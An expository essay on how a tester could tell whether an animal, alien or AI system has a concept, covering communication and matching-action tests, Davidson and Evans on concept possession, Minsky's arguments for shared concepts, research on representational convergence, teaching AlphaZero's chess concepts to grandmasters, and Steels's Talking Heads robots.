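# Recognising an intelligence through shared concepts: communication and matching action as tests

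## What it means to have a concept and to share one

A concept is a way of sorting things, drawing inferences about them and acting on them that carries over to new cases. Examples are "same", "prime" and "high-risk". People usually find out whether someone else has a concept by talking with them, and the question rarely comes up. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, notes that researchers have asked this question about animals, infants, patients whose language is impaired after a brain injury and, in recent years, AI systems that produce fluent text. The abstract suggests that the methods developed for animals, children and patients could also be used for machines.

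One way to find out whether an agent has a concept is to communicate the concept to it, using whatever signals both sides can manage, and then watch whether it acts as something with that concept would. The first part is a communication test, which checks whether the agent sends and answers signals about the concept correctly. The second part looks for confirming action, meaning behaviour that fits the communicated concept and would be unlikely without it. If the agent passes both parts and the tester can show that the match was not luck, the tester has some evidence that the agent has the concept. How strong that evidence is depends on what counts as having a concept, and philosophers disagree widely about how much that requires.

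### Why signals and actions need each other

Signals alone are weak evidence of a mind because a device without one can produce the right signals. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, discussed a case of two attacking planes, one flown by a kamikaze pilot and the other by a heat-seeking device. He agreed that an exchange of messages might convince us that a live pilot was flying one of them, but only if the exchange were varied enough. If we send only commands and get back only "Yessir", we could be talking to a tape. On his analysis, we are impressed by the range of input to which the pilot responds appropriately, and it hardly matters that the input is conversation. Range alone is not enough either. Bennett imagined a hard-wired machine with an enormous stock of replies and no capacity to learn, which would get through the dialogue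 but, in his view, still have no mind.

A further weakness is that conversation alone may not show what the words are about. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who wrote a great deal on how people interpret one another, discussed Alan Turing's proposal to count a computer as thinking if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. As his editor Marcia Cavell summarises the argument, good answers are evidence that the machine has the syntax of the language right, but not that it means anything, because the questioner never sees which things in the world prompt which words. An agent could produce the sign for "same" at all the right points in a conversation without ever having compared two objects.

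Action alone also fails to show that an agent has a concept. A thermostat does the right thing whenever the room cools, but few people would say that it thinks the room is cold. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson describes an observer who has never heard of heat-seeking missiles and can explain the movements of one only by supposing that it wants to destroy an airplane. The observer might be justified in saying so but would still be wrong. The missile moves as it does because its designers had that desire and the relevant beliefs, and it lacks the range of behaviour expected of a thinking creature. This would be a false pass, in which an agent passes a test without having the concept.

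Actions can also mislead because, as Bennett pointed out, we can infer what an animal thinks from its actions only if we assume something about what it wants, and vice versa. He was commenting on experiments in which a chimpanzee called Sarah watched a human actor and then chose among photographs. She could have been predicting what the actor would do or picking the outcome she liked. A signal that sets the task helps to distinguish these possibilities, but only if the animal has understood the task. Bennett would have preferred experiments in which the animal pursues its own goals.

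Communication and matching action each cover part of the other's weakness as a test, but together they still fall well short of proving that something has a concept. A vending machine takes a signal and delivers the matching item every time, yet nobody credits it with the concept of a chocolate bar. It has one response for each button and can't carry these over to new cases, so somebody has to fit a new button for each new product.

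### Extension, possession and sharing

The extension of a concept is the set of things to which it applies. The extension of "prime" is the set 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. "Same" applies to things taken two at a time, so its extension is a set of pairs. Different concepts can have the same extension. In an example of Davidson's, a certain oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so "that oak tree" and "the oldest tree in sight" pick out the same tree, yet a person can believe that a cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight. A test narrows down the concept even less than the full extension would, because it samples only a few members, and some other concept will always apply to those as well.

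The tests are meant to show, from what an agent says and does, whether it has a concept. Having a concept seems to come in degrees. Even Davidson, who set strict requirements for it, wrote that there is a continuum of cases and little point in deciding exactly where thought begins. Bulov, a philosopher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, treats a concept as a single ability that coordinates a set of others, and argues that this helps to make sense of how an agent can have a concept only in part.

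A tester and an agent share a concept when both have it, so that they apply it alike in old cases and in new ones. A mathematician who knows a hundred theorems about primes can share the concept "prime" with a ten-year-old who knows none. According to *Communicating Content*, two speakers may have the same concept, and so be talking about the same thing, while differing in the beliefs and inferences they attach to the word. They need not even use the same word. Davidson argued that if the last two speakers on earth spoke Sherpa and English, they could still understand each other, provided that each gave the other something interpretable. In his view, sharing a thought requires only that two states of mind be similar enough for each party to interpret the other, not that both heads contain some identical item. A tester can observe this kind of similarity in how the agent uses the concept.

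### An agent behind a wall

Suppose an agent sits behind a wall. It may be a person, an ape, a robot or something nobody has met before. A shelf runs through a gap in the wall, so the tester can see the objects on it but never the agent. The concept under test is "same", and we assume for now that the tester and the agent have already agreed on a tone that stands for it.

In the communication test, the tester puts two objects on the shelf, and the agent should sound the tone if they are the same and keep silent if they are not. In the action test, the tester puts down a sample, say a red cube, and next to it two other objects, a red cube and a blue ball. The tester then sounds the tone, and the agent should move the object that matches the sample forward.

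If an agent does well on both tests, whether it has the concept "same" still depends on which of three standards one applies: sorting cases correctly, drawing inferences with the concept and recombining it with others, or grasping that one can be mistaken in applying it. In human adults these abilities usually occur together, so a tester who has seen one can reasonably expect the rest. An unfamiliar agent may have one without the others. The 2026 talk abstract claims that current AI models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, which is a reason to test for each ability separately.

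### Sorting cases correctly

On the weakest standard, an agent has a concept if it can reliably distinguish the things the concept applies to from those it does not. Davidson noted that many philosophers and psychologists use the word this way, particularly admirers of clever animals. The standard is attractive because it does not require language and can be tested directly by experiment. The agent behind the wall would have to move the matching object more often than chance, using objects it had never met before. Without that last condition, which makes the experiment a transfer test, the agent could pass by remembering particular pairs.

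Davidson argued that telling things apart is not enough for having a concept. If it were, an earthworm would have the concepts of dry and moist, and we would have to credit sunflowers with the concepts of day and night. Mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes. A hummingbird feeds on flowers in a certain range of colours because evolution has fitted it to do so, and that explanation does not require the bird to have a concept. Responding to new cases is also weaker evidence of a concept than one might hope. Davidson granted that a creature may react to new stimuli as it has come to react to old ones, but he did not think that this gave it any thoughts.

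This is partly a dispute over a word, as Davidson more or less admitted when he said that he wished to "reserve" the term for something richer. A defender of the sorting standard can accept that the earthworm has a concept, though a very thin one. But then passing the sorting test tells us very little about the agent. Bennett warned that the laxer the criteria for calling an animal conscious, the less one has said by calling it so, and the same applies to saying that it has a concept.

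"Same" is a somewhat harder case than "moist", because no single stimulus goes with it. A pair of red cubes and a pair of blue balls are both examples of "same", but they have no colour or shape in common. An agent that sorts new pairs correctly must be comparing the objects in each pair in some way, which rules out a mechanism like the sunflower's. But the agent could still be a circuit that subtracts one camera image from another and sounds a tone when nothing is left.

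### Drawing inferences and recombining the concept

A more demanding standard asks what else the agent can do with the concept. Someone who has "same" can deny it as well as affirm it, can join it to other concepts ("same colour", "same shape"), and can draw conclusions from it. The best-known version comes from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who in 1982 proposed what he called the Generality Constraint. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, quote and dissect it. Write "*a* is *F*" for the thought that some object *a* has some property *F*. Evans held that anyone who can think this must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which they have a conception. He held the same for the other half of the thought, so that each thought lies where two series cross:

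- *a* is *F*, *b* is *F*, *c* is *F*, …
- *a* is *F*, *a* is *G*, *a* is *H*, …

On this view, thinking of something as *F* is an ability that an agent can use on one object, *a*, and again on another, *b*. An agent that can think of ten objects and ten properties should therefore be able to think a hundred simple thoughts, including many it has never had, whereas a vending machine has only as many responses as it has buttons.

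Evans limited the claim to properties of a suitable category for the object, so a person who understands "Two is prime" need not understand "Caesar is prime". He also conceded that the constraint may be an ideal that our actual thinking meets only approximately.

The main objection to the strong form of the generality constraint is that ordinary people seem to fail it. "Obama passed the health care bill" is easy to understand. "The health care bill passed Obama" is also grammatical, but Clapp and Duhau observe that, without context, we have no idea what would make it true. *The generality of particular thought* also argues against the strong version and for a weaker one. It would be unfair to fail an ape or a machine for not meeting a standard that human testers don't seem to meet either.

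Clapp and Duhau think Evans's constraint is a schema that leaves three things open: what counts as being able to entertain a thought, what counts as entertaining it, and which recombinations, and how many, the thinker must manage. The constraint is implausible if all three are set strictly and trivial if all three are set loosely. Evans meant it as a constraint on theories of human thought, but the philosophers Elisabeth Camp and Peter Carruthers have since used it as a tester would, as a criterion for whether a creature has conceptual thought at all. On Clapp and Duhau's reading, Camp requires that the creature be able to think the thought independently of any particular stimulus, while Carruthers requires only that it manage some of the recombinations. A tester therefore has to say in advance which recombinations will count, because otherwise almost any result could pass as a success or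 a failure.

This is quite practical behind the wall. Suppose the agent has signals for "same", "not", "colour", "shape" and "size". "Same" and "not same" combine with the three features to give six instructions. The tester trains the agent on four of them, then observes what it does the first time it hears the other two, "not same shape" and "not same size". To test inference, the tester can put an object under a cover and signal that it is the same as the red cube. If the agent is then asked to match the covered object and moves a red cube, it has used "same" to reach a conclusion about something it could not inspect. An image-subtracting circuit could not do this, because it would have no image of the covered object to subtract.

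### Grasping that one can be mistaken

Davidson set a stricter condition, reserving the word "concept" for cases where it makes sense to speak of a mistake from the creature's own point of view. An earthworm that eats poison has made no mistake in this sense, because it has not taken one thing for another. The poison simply caused it to eat. A robot built to survive in hostile terrain can go wrong only by its designers' standards. On this view, a creature has the concept of a cat only if it can understand the idea of judging something to be a cat when it is not one.

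Davidson combined this standard with a much more controversial thesis, that only creatures with language have thoughts. *Thought and Talk* (Davidson, 1975) introduced the thesis and discussed the philosopher Norman Malcolm's dog, and *Rational Animals* develops the thesis further. In the later paper, the dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves unseen into a maple, and the dog barks at the oak. Malcolm would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and found no way to answer. He also could not see how the dog could believe that something was a tree without believing that trees grow, need water, burn and so on. He admitted that these considerations suggest only that there probably cannot be much thought without language.

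The main argument therefore takes a different route. The first of its two steps is that a creature must have the concept of belief to have any beliefs. Davidson illustrates this with surprise. I believe there is a coin in my pocket, but I empty the pocket and find none. A creature without beliefs about its own beliefs could be startled by this, but to be surprised, I have to notice the contrast between what I believed and what is so, and that is a belief about a belief. Anyone who has beliefs can be surprised, so every believer needs the concept of belief, and with it the idea of a truth that does not depend on what anyone thinks.

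Davidson's second step is to claim that only language can supply this idea. He thought it clear that communication is enough to show a grasp of the contrast between belief and truth, because I can disagree with someone only if I take us both to be talking about the same world. He also thought communication was necessary, but he wrote, "I do not know how to show this," and offered an analogy instead. A man bolted to the ground can tell in which direction an object lies but not how far away it is. If he can move, he can take a second bearing and triangulate the distance. Davidson suggested that our sense of an objective world comes from a similar triangle, with two creatures at its base, an object at its apex, and language as the line between the creatures.

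His later essay *The Second Person* develops the triangle further. When a child learns to say "table" near a table, why should we say that the child is responding to the table, and not to the light at its eyes or the firing of its nerves? All of these belong to one causal chain, and the nearer causes are more reliable. Davidson's answer was that we find tables similar, the child finds tables similar, and we find the child's responses similar. The line from the child and the line from us cross at the table, and that makes the table the stimulus. Without a second creature, he thought, the question of what the child's responses are about would have no answer. He added that this crossing is necessary for having a concept but not sufficient, because the two creatures must also know that they stand in this relation, which requires communication.

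The thesis denies that animals and infants have beliefs, and this is the obvious objection to it. Davidson accepted this about dogs, but Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), argues that he gave no sufficient reason for it. According to Roskies, "the concept of a belief" could mean the full concept that psychologists look for when they test whether a child understands other people's beliefs, a weaker grasp of objective reality, or an ability in between to attribute mental states to others. Roskies argues that on each reading, findings from developmental and comparative psychology make at least one of Davidson's premises false. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes its meaning between them, and then the conclusion does not follow. In the section *Davidson's Master Argument*, Roskies adds that nothing in triangulation requires the more robust concept. Sensible, predictable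 behaviour can also be fallible evidence of belief, just as a rash is evidence of Lyme disease although some patients have no rash and many rashes have other causes. Roskies notes, however, that then unpublished work by the psychologist Susan Carey calls some of the animal and infant findings into question.

The objection seems strong against the claim about language, but it does much less damage to the standard itself. One can hold that a grasp of one's own possible error is the best sign of a concept, and leave open whether only speakers have that grasp. Davidson discussed a case, imagined by the philosopher Donald Weiss, that shows what the sign might look like without words. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who has no language and whom people watch through one-way mirrors. He heats a piece of metal, fails to hammer it out, tries again, paces about, and sits still for fifteen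 minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson complained that Weiss's description begged the question, but he agreed that if Arthur really was surprised, he had beliefs.

The tester at the wall is in much the same position as Arthur's observers, but can arrange the surprise. The tester can make one of the two objects look exactly like the sample from the agent's side but have a notch at the back, and turn it round once the agent has moved it forward. A startled agent might pause, but one that grasps its mistake should take the answer back, by withdrawing the object or signalling "not same", and on later trials should check the backs of objects before answering. The discovery must bring no reward or penalty, because otherwise ordinary conditioning could explain the change, and Davidson was right that a creature can learn how to act without learning that anything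 is the case. An engineer could still build a machine with a routine for taking answers back, so the tester would have to find out how widely the routine applies and whether the agent ever corrects itself in a way that nobody had planned for.

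## Choosing a concept that a stranger could be expected to share

The tester at the wall picked "same" without asking whether the agent was likely to have it. The choice matters because an intelligent agent may lack the concept being tested. A blind agent would fail a test on "red" however clever it was, and someone who had never come across money would fail one on "overpriced". The tester would learn almost nothing from either failure, because an agent with many other concepts would fail in the same way as an agent with none. The tester therefore needs some reason to expect a particular concept in a mind that may have nothing else in common with ours.

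### What any problem-solver would need

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) offered two such reasons, though he admitted that his arguments were "very weak". He was asking whether we could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate. By intelligence he meant the ability to solve hard problems, such as how to build spaceships. Anything that solves such problems has limited space, time and materials, and Minsky thought these limits would push very different minds towards some of the same ideas.

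His economics argument is that a mind needs the concept of an object to manage space and materials, and the concept of a goal to manage its time. A scene with 50 features, each either present or absent, has about a quadrillion possible combinations (2 to the power of 50). An agent that remembered whole scenes would almost never see the same one twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. If it divides scenes into objects, some parts stay the same while others change, and it can use today what it learned about one part yesterday. The concept of a cause helps for a similar reason, because an agent that can trace a change to one feature has a better idea of which of its actions would produce that change.

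Minsky considered the objection that aliens might perceive scenes whole, without dividing them into objects. He answered that this would handicap them too much, because a memory that worked like a hologram would match two scenes only if they were almost identical and would be very bad at picking out relations between parts. His argument about goals relied on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s described a problem-solver that makes progress by replacing a hard problem with easier ones. He could not prove that every intelligence must do this, but he knew of no other idea as powerful.

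The strength of an argument from the lack of known alternatives depends on how thoroughly people have searched for them. Neural networks have since solved many hard problems without engineers building in symbols for objects or causes, although the networks may develop something equivalent in training.

### Why counting might turn up everywhere

Economics might explain why a stranger has some concept of an object or a number, but not why its concept would match ours. To explain the match, Minsky relied on his sparseness principle, which holds that if fairly simple processes produce two similar things, the two will usually be identical. There are few simple sets of rules, so two minds that start their search among simple rules will tend to find the same ones.

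Minsky's evidence was a small survey of Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols. He and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote out such machines one by one and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols longer by one, over and over. Minsky regarded this as a kind of counting and called these devices A-machines. He thought a machine that counted in some similar but different way would have to be far more complicated, so a growing mind would come across many A-machines first.

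Minsky added that arithmetic resists small changes. Suppose we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and by the time everything is consistent we have only renamed the numbers. Or suppose we make 139 and 145 the same number. Then 6 is equal to 0, and 4 + 5 is 3. Minsky thought such systems useless for keeping track of real things. That seems too strong, because a clock face does the same with 12 (five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock), and creatures on a spinning planet might well find that useful. But it wouldn't work for counting sheep, and for that there does seem to be only one arithmetic.

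The survey supports much less than Minsky concluded from it. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of rules, so a few thousand is a tiny sample from the simplest end. Minsky inferred that any rival way of counting must be complicated because none had turned up, not because he had found one and measured its complexity. He and Bobrow also decided which machines were interesting. The format probably favoured this result too, since lengthening a string is about the least that such a machine can do without stopping, erasing or looping. Stephen Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, draws a very different lesson from exploring simple programs, holding that almost any program whose behaviour is not obviously simple can behave in ways as sophisticated as anything else.

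Evolution also may not search in the order that Minsky's list suggests. His claim that any evolution must first try combinations of relatively simple parts is plausible, but what is simple for a nervous system may not be simple for a Turing machine. Minsky warned that introspection is a poor guide to what is simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy to us but might astonish some aliens.

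An A-machine cannot tell three objects from four, so it would not have the concept of number even by the weakest standard, which is sorting cases correctly. Even if A-machines arise in every evolving mind, the survey makes it plausible at most that the raw material for counting is easy to come by.

The simpler a concept is, the more likely a stranger is to have it, but also the more likely a mindless device is to give the right answers. Counting alone is a poor choice for that reason. "Prime" may be a better one, because picking out primes takes more than producing the next number, and the concept still follows from arithmetic that Minsky expected us to share with a stranger.

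Beyond arithmetic, Minsky suggested utility, simple program-like processes and perhaps objects, goals and memory. He wrote that sparseness has to fail at some point, because complicated things can have all kinds of variations. A concept like "high-risk" is surely past that point, since it depends on what the agent stands to lose. Minsky also used simplicity to argue that two people who say "green" probably mean the same thing, an argument relevant to how a tester can rule out rival concepts.

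### Recognising a designer without any exchange

A tester might hope to recognise an intelligence from the things it has made, without choosing a concept at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagined landing on an alien planet and finding a machine whose purpose he could not guess. It had superconducting cables carrying large currents and dozens of gears that meshed perfectly. He thought we could tell that something had designed the machine, because we know what gears are for. They carry force from one place to another, and most randomly shaped pieces of metal turning against each other would jam or fly apart. Hard metal solves another problem, keeping a shape for a long time.

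Yudkowsky did not think this works for every conceivable mind. If an alien's goals changed at random from moment to moment, no lasting machine would serve them, and we would have nothing to recognise. The argument works only if the alien's goals have some order and we expect that order. Like Minsky's economics argument, it relies on problems that arise whatever one's final aims are.

But evolution also solves such problems, and it does not think. The young of some planthoppers, which are small jumping insects, have toothed gears that keep their hind legs in step, and electric eels generate electricity. Minsky himself distinguished intelligence from evolution by speed. He roughly estimated that evolution took a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people took hundreds of person-years. But if we found a machine on a planet, we could not tell from the machine how long it took to develop.

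Complexity alone doesn't show that something was designed, either. Reproducing a heap of mud grain by grain would require an enormous description, but the heap is no evidence of a designer. A salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron would be very good evidence, even though a few sentences describe it completely, because we know that salt naturally forms cubes. On an alien planet we would know much less about what happens naturally.

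The gleaming machine could still help the tester choose a concept. If the maker of the gears has a mind, it probably has some way of comparing numbers of teeth, so number would be a sensible concept to try first. The tester would have to send the maker something and see what came back to find out whether it has that concept or only a process that produces good gears.

### Numbers as an opening message

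Several proposals for interstellar messages begin with arithmetic for much the same reasons. In 1960 the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for such messages that starts with elementary mathematics and uses it to build other ideas, including ideas about social life. Minsky's intuition was that sparseness would support Freudenthal's logical, mathematical and physical arguments, and even his miniature models of social and administrative matters. That is generous to the social models, because by Minsky's own account social concepts should have many alternatives. How a receiver could learn the signs is a separate problem.

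In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send 1,679 binary digits towards the star cluster M13. The number 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, so the digits can be arranged in a rectangle in only two ways, apart from a single line. One of these arrangements shows a picture that begins with the numbers from one to ten. The receiver can use the primes to work out how to lay out the digits, but it first has to think of arranging them as a picture. An alien without anything like sight could factorise 1,679 at once and still not understand the message.

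Senders could also use primes more simply, as a string of pulses in groups of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. Few natural processes would produce such a series. Single primes do occur in nature, since some cicadas emerge every 13 years and others every 17, without any understanding of primes. But a long run of primes in order, with none missing, is much harder to explain by biology or luck.

Wolfram raises a more general doubt about how we recognise intelligence. He describes a spacecraft that finds a planet covered in swirling patterns. It sends a probe, the pattern changes a little, and the spacecraft analyses the change and sends another probe. Before long the two seem to be having a conversation. He argues that the computations in the swirls are as sophisticated as those in our brains, so at an abstract level the weather is also an intelligence, though an alien one. Similarly, *A New Kind of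 Science* notes that we cannot easily tell whether birdsong or whale song involves intelligence, and that even with an unfamiliar human language it can be almost impossible to hear whether someone is saying anything meaningful.

If Wolfram is right, complexity and responsiveness are useless as signs of a mind like ours, but his argument is a much weaker objection to a test for a particular concept. In the story, the swirls respond to the probe, but we have no reason to think they would answer 2, 3, 5 with 7, 11, 13. Minsky had a blunt answer to the suggestion that storms and stones might be intelligent in other ways: if we cannot say how their intelligence resembles ours, it makes no sense to use the same word. Wolfram comes close to this view himself. He grants that there is no obvious way to ascribe purposes to the weather, and suggests that minds communicate through "robust concepts",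 which survive translation from one mind to another. The tester is looking for concepts of this kind. Wolfram thinks "excitement" might be shared with a dog, but probably not with a storm.

Aliens might also have minds and still not understand us. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent*, ask us to imagine aliens who see us roughly as we see fish. Such aliens would not take our numbers, equations or art as the work of intelligent beings. On their account, human intelligence evolved to make up for our lack of natural weapons and defences, and a species with other adaptations might have an intelligence that serves quite different purposes. They add that social position shapes how any being comes to know the world, and we know nothing about alien societies.

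Szocik and Abylkasymova are mostly describing a possibility, and they concede that strong arguments suggest all intelligence relies on similar ways of solving problems. The possibility still matters for testing, because an alien could have the concept "prime" and not treat a list of primes as a greeting, just as a person who hears a woodpecker tap three times does not tap back four. The alien's silence would then be a missed concept, meaning that it fails the test although it has the concept.

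### Whether separately trained AI systems converge

These arguments can't be tested on an alien, but AI systems offer a partial substitute. If systems that learned separately organise the world in the same way, that is some reason to expect a stranger to do so too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are both shadows of one world, so networks trained on either should come to represent that world alike. The paper's explanation has something in common with sparseness. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so a network that has to do more has fewer representations available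 to it.

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues took an input, found the inputs with the most similar representations in each network (its nearest neighbours), and measured how much the two sets overlapped. If a photograph of a harbour has ten nearest neighbours in each network, and six are the same in both, the overlap for that photograph is 0.6. The score is the average overlap over all the photographs.

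Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks represented images more similarly than the weak ones did. They also compared language models with vision models by checking whether Wikipedia captions that lay close together in the language model belonged to pictures that lay close together in the vision model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations tended to match those of the vision models. The researchers acknowledged that differences between the senses limit this similarity, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

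However, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher scores without being any more alike. One cause is the length of the lists. Many similarity measures give even two unrelated networks a positive score, which grows roughly as *d*/*n*, where *d* is the length of the lists and *n* is the number of inputs. The other cause is depth. A network processes its input in successive layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so the deeper pair will usually have a higher best score even if all the scores are random.

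Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that the harbour in one network might be matched with a caption about a cat in the other. They recalculated the score many times on shuffled pairs, including the choice of the best layers, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs. It survived for the overlap of nearest neighbours, where chance matters much less, because with 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, unrelated networks would overlap by only 1% on average. The distances between neighbours did not converge, so the networks seem to be growing more similar in which inputs they place closest together, but not in how close they place them.

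The argument was still going on in October 2026. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend also differ from those that lost it in what they compare, so the contrast may not be simply between local and global structure. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove the global trend, which would leave global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

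Other results suggest that some of the similarity has little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models agreed mainly in how they processed their inputs, and most strongly on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. On a common measure of whole-arrangement similarity, untrained networks with random settings scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. A shared design can evidently produce a high score before a network has learned anything.

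All this is rather weak support for expecting a stranger to share our concepts, because engineers built many of the networks on similar plans and trained them on pictures and text that people made. Brains would be a better comparison, since nobody designed them. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis predicts that if brains share the same representation, larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that handle images as well as text should all match brain activity more closely. But human brains produced the training data, so even a close match would tell us little about minds that had never been in contact with ours.

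Systems with similar representations also do not necessarily share concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what the representations are about, and that a stronger version may have to take into account how a system uses them in its tasks. A tester who asks for matching action already examines something like this use.

AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company Google DeepMind, is a somewhat better stand-in for a stranger, because it learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations AlphaZero developed in training. Minsky would have expected this sort of result, but AlphaZero shared the rules of chess with us from the start, and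 those rules limit which ideas are useful.

### Teaching a concept that is not yet shared

If the tester and the agent do not share a suitable concept, one can try to teach it to the other. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

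They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal representations. At each position AlphaZero explores possible continuations and settles on the best. Let *z*⁺ be the network's internal activity at a point along the line that it chose, and *z*⁻ the activity at the same depth along a worse line. Schut and colleagues searched for a list of weights *v*, with as few weights other than zero as possible, such that

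*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Such a *v* picks out something that the chosen plan has more of than the rejected one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.)

This produces many candidates, and most of them are useless. The researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. This student trained on some examples of the concept and was tested on others. The researchers discarded the 97.6% of concepts that it failed to learn. On the concepts that passed, the student improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the gain did not come merely from watching a stronger player. The researchers then discarded 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not account for them consistently better than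 human games did.

Each grandmaster first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

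| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle a grandmaster chose the natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5, waits for Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. This apparently wasteful detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king so much that White can later sacrifice the queen and come out better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who worked on this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

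Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual calculation cannot give much less than 0.3 with eight gains, three ties and two losses. Even with the larger error, the gain would be hard to attribute to luck alone, but only four players took part, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

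It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have picked up a general habit of looking for strange, quiet moves, although the researchers think that players at this level do so anyway. The experiment with the student network controlled for this sort of effect by including training on random positions, but the experiment with the grandmasters had no such control. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then taken the same final test. Without that comparison, the scores are better evidence that the grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero than that they learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues also found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for a concept had in common, so nobody could check the players' understanding by asking them to state the concept.

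Teaching a concept has one advantage over testing for one the agent may already have, because the tester gets a score from before the teaching to compare against. The first grandmaster got none of 12 puzzles right before the teaching and 5 of 12 after it, so whatever produced the correct moves was probably not in use at the start. If an agent behind a wall matched objects correctly from the first trial, the tester would have no such comparison.

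*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing silent examples with conversation. A language model with AlphaZero's skill could work out what a player already understands, design puzzles just beyond that and answer questions. This might well teach more, but it would make the test harder to interpret, because each learner would have a different lesson, shaped partly by their own replies. The method also depends on a cooperative teacher, and Kim and colleagues accept that it may not suit a model that sets out to deceive.

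## Agreeing on signals without a common language and checking them against a goal

The earlier test of "same" assumed that the tester and the agent behind the wall had already agreed on a tone for it. Two strangers would have to reach that agreement on their own, and neither could explain a signal to the other, because the explanation would need signals too. But they can both perceive and act on some of the same things. If one sends a signal and the other moves an object, the first can see whether it was the intended object and, if not, point to the right one.

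### One round of the guessing game

*The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes robots that built up a vocabulary in this way. Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, first exhibited them in Antwerp in 1999. Two motorised cameras stood about a metre apart, facing a white board with geometric figures on it. For each game, a computer picked two software agents at random from a larger population and loaded one into each camera, one as speaker and the other as hearer. No agent could look inside another. Steels gave the agents syllables for making words and ensured that every word arrived without errors, but they had to work out the meanings themselves.

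The speaker first turns its camera to part of the board, divides the image into segments and picks one as the topic. The hearer learns which part of the board the speaker is looking at, but not which object it has picked. In one of Steels's examples, the scene contains a triangle and a rectangle, and the speaker picks the triangle. The agents measure each object's horizontal position, vertical position and shade of grey on scales from 0 to 1. The triangle scores 0.35, 0.40 and 0.33, and the rectangle scores 0.70, 0.85 and 0.33.

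It then looks for a category that fits the triangle and nothing else in the scene. The agents form categories by cutting a scale in half, and they cut the halves again when they need finer distinctions. Shade is no use here, because both objects have the same value. But cutting the vertical scale at 0.5 puts the triangle in the lower half and the rectangle in the upper half, so "lower" will do. (The label is Steels's. The agent only has the range from 0 to 0.5.)

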